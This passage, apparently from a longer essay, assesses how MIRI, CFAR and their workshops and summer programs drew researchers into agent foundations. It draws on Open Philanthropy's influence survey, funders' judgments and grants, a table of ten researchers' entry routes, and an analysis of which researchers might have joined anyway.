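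The influences that did best on most measures included the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, university and local effective altruism groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. CFAR, LessWrong and OpenAI were in a second group, which did as well on some measures but worse on others. Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named CFAR among their four most important factors, but answers varied so much that CFAR still ranked fourth among the specific people, organizations and other influences that Open Philanthropy tracked.

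Neither MIRI nor SPARC is among the ten highest scores on either measure. Open Philanthropy published only those scores because it thought low ones would make organizations look worse than the evidence justified. MIRI's rank also depends on how credit for joint programs is divided. When someone named AIRCS or the summer program, Open Philanthropy followed Salamon's advice and gave half the credit to MIRI and half to CFAR. This was the most common case in which it split credit for the organizations people rated. So the joint programs mattered to some respondents, and part of CFAR's score came from workshops that MIRI paid for. LessWrong's score leaves out Yudkowsky's essays, which respondents were asked to count separately. His writing seems to have mattered more to these respondents than MIRI, which he founded.

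Eli Rose, who ran the survey with his colleague Claire Zabel, estimated how respondents divided the credit for their largest influences. Organizations received about 40%, conversations with particular people 30%, books and articles 15%, and local groups and discussion sites 10%. The large share for conversations fits what Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen said they had gained from the summer program. These percentages leave out influences such as a supportive family or a naturally open mind. About half of the factors people named had no clear connection with effective altruism, LessWrong or the organizations around them.

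### What the answers cannot show

People are unreliable judges of what changed their lives. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents chose from a list that included it, but 13th or 15th when they had to name influences themselves. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was running the survey and that it funded many of the other organizations. Of 50 respondents examined more closely, about 20% named an organization, book or site as one of the most important influences in their lives, then ranked something else above it when they saw the list. Leaders of MIRI and CFAR had also commented on the questionnaire, and some of the advisers who recommended respondents worked for organizations on the list.

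The survey also covered mostly people for whom things had gone well. Someone who left the field because of a bad workshop experience would not have received an invitation. Rose found that respondents gave negative answers more often about organizations and writings associated with the rationality community (the circles around LessWrong and CFAR) than about others, though some still had a large positive effect overall. If even the people who stayed were more critical of these influences, the number who left because of them may not be small.

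Rose thought most of the reported effects happened between 2015 and 2018, a period that includes most of the summer programs but only the first year of AIRCS. The survey also covered many kinds of work besides AI safety and had no separate results for agent foundations. It is good evidence that CFAR and LessWrong helped bring people to work on long-term risks, but weak evidence about who became a mathematician working on logical uncertainty.

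Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey had first heard of these ideas at a median age of 20. Asked what age would have been best, they gave an average answer of 16, and only five wished they had heard later. Many would have chosen a different subject at university. Rose suspected that people remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to their present views than they were, but still thought the answers made outreach to secondary schools look more promising. The survey covered only people who eventually took to these ideas, so it leaves out classmates who would have found an early introduction unwelcome.

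The people Open Philanthropy chose were somewhat more likely to have discovered these ideas through LessWrong or Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel than respondents to a large general survey of the effective altruism movement, also from 2020. A friend, partner or other personal contact had played some part in 36% of cases. *EA Survey 2022* reports that LessWrong had become a less common place to first hear about effective altruism, while personal contacts, podcasts and university groups had become more common. This need not mean that fewer mathematicians were finding agent foundations through LessWrong, since most effective altruists never take up AI research.

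### What funders thought

Funders valued MIRI's recruiting even when they doubted its research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who included Christiano, Steinhardt and Amodei, did not think solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial to making AI safe. They thought the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy summarized the papers they reviewed as comparable to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

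Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, partly to increase the number of technical people thinking carefully about AI safety. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI mostly attracted people who would not otherwise have done safety research at a leading AI company, where it guessed they would have been more useful. It also credited MIRI for its early support of CFAR and SPARC.

But Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid of being associated with MIRI if they worked on it. Hiring counts don't include this effect. In 2016, a participant in one of CFAR's workshops similarly complained of "a huge image problem". If MIRI recruited a few dozen people and put off a few hundred academics, its net effect on the size of the field could have been negative. Nobody can count those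 academics, but this is a serious possibility, since the 2013 workshops drew only three people with faculty posts.

Open Philanthropy gave much more later. Its general support for MIRI from 2016 to 2020 came to about $14.6 million, counting the later grants listed in its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). More than half of that was a $7.7 million grant in 2020, the year the workshops stopped. MIRI also received $529,000 in 2018 through two grants that the Long-Term Future Fund recommended. All this money was general support, and a committee set the size of the 2019 grant by combining its members' judgments, so the amounts do not show how much anyone thought the recruiting alone was worth.

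These judgments are also not independent of the other evidence. Funders looked at the same few hires that MIRI reported, and because the field was so small, they often had to ask advisers who knew the people involved. Christiano had worked with MIRI, and he and Steinhardt had helped found SPARC. Open Philanthropy knew about Christiano's work with MIRI and asked MIRI to submit mostly recent papers, partly to avoid work he had contributed to.

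### How ten researchers came in

Few agent foundations researchers have published an account of how they started, but records of meetings, jobs and posts show where each first came into contact with the community, or at least the earliest trace of that contact.

| Researcher | Earliest documented contact | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nate Soares | MIRI research workshop | joined MIRI in 2014 and later directed it |
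| Benya Fallenstein | MIRI research workshop | joined MIRI in 2014 |
| Scott Garrabrant | LessWrong meetup, Los Angeles | MIRIx, then MIRI's staff in 2015 |
| Abram Demski | LessWrong meetup, Los Angeles | MIRIx, then MIRI's staff |
| Sam Eisenstat | MIRIx group, Waterloo | joined MIRI in 2017 |
| Vanessa Kosoy | MIRI's research forum | paid associate of MIRI, then her own research program |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | MIRI Summer Fellows Program | associate of MIRI, then its staff |
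| Alex Appel | MIRI internship, 2018 | infra-Bayesianism, with Kosoy |
| John Wentworth | MIRI Summer Fellows Program, 2019 | independent research |
| Dalcy Ku | Atlas Fellowship, 2023 | Dovetail fellowship |

Only Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen described their own routes in any detail. The earliest trace of a person often comes after their first contact with the community, because someone who applied to a MIRI workshop in 2013 must already have heard of MIRI, quite possibly through LessWrong. The table also includes only people who went on to do research, so it can't show which venue recruited most efficiently.

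The table does show that small, cheap venues were important. Garrabrant and Demski met at a gathering that cost MIRI nothing. Nobody in the table came through AIRCS, which is not surprising, since MIRI used it mainly to look for engineers. Only Ku came through a program for teenagers.

There seems to be no published count of people working on agent foundations today. The organizers of the March 2026 meeting in Pittsburgh planned for about 35 participants. The ILIAD conference planned for 150 to 200 that August. Agent foundations made up one-fifth of its tracks in 2024, and the same share of participants would be 30 to 40 people. The similarity of these figures is only weak confirmation, because the events had organizers in common, and both included newcomers and missed some established researchers. A reasonable guess is that 30 to 70 people work seriously on the subject. Even 30 would be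 a large increase from 2013, when MIRI had one full-time researcher.

### Who would have come anyway

Suppose that six of the 30 people at a summer program later become researchers, a success rate of 20%. The organizers chose people who were able and already interested, so four of the six might have become researchers without the program. In that case the program produced two researchers, and the 20% rate is three times its actual effect.

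The best way to measure the effect on recruitment would have been to compare similar people who did and did not attend. In 2018, more than 170 people applied for 30 places in the summer program. The organizers could have listed 60 applicants they would gladly have taken, admitted half of them by lottery, and checked on all 60 a few years later. They understandably did not, since they wanted the best 30 and had no staff to spare for the follow-up.

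Even admitting applicants by lottery might not have shown whether the programs produced more researchers. If 10% of those admitted became researchers, against 5% of those turned away, one year's applicants would have included about three researchers among those admitted and one or two among those turned away, a difference that could easily be luck. Over five years at that size, the totals would have been about 15 and seven or eight, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. An effect of this size would still have been very valuable, but the programs were too small to measure it, so the lack of statistical proof is not much of an argument against them.

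Without such a comparison, one has to ask participants what they would have done otherwise. To help its respondents answer, Open Philanthropy told them to compare themselves with people from similar backgrounds, such as siblings or classmates. Garrabrant said that without the 2015 summer program he would probably have joined MIRI about six months later. If he would otherwise have spent five years there, the program added a tenth to his time at MIRI, but he is one whole researcher in MIRI's count.

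By the same reasoning, AIRCS may have helped recruitment more than its hiring rate suggests. A mathematician who spends his evenings on logical uncertainty is easy to recruit but likely to turn up anyway. An engineer with a good job at a technology company is much less likely to accept an offer from MIRI, but if he does, the workshop probably made the difference. Events for people who are not yet committed will therefore tend to have low hiring rates but large effects on the people they persuade. It is uncertain how far this applies to AIRCS, since some participants, such as Milchior, came because they had already applied to MIRI.
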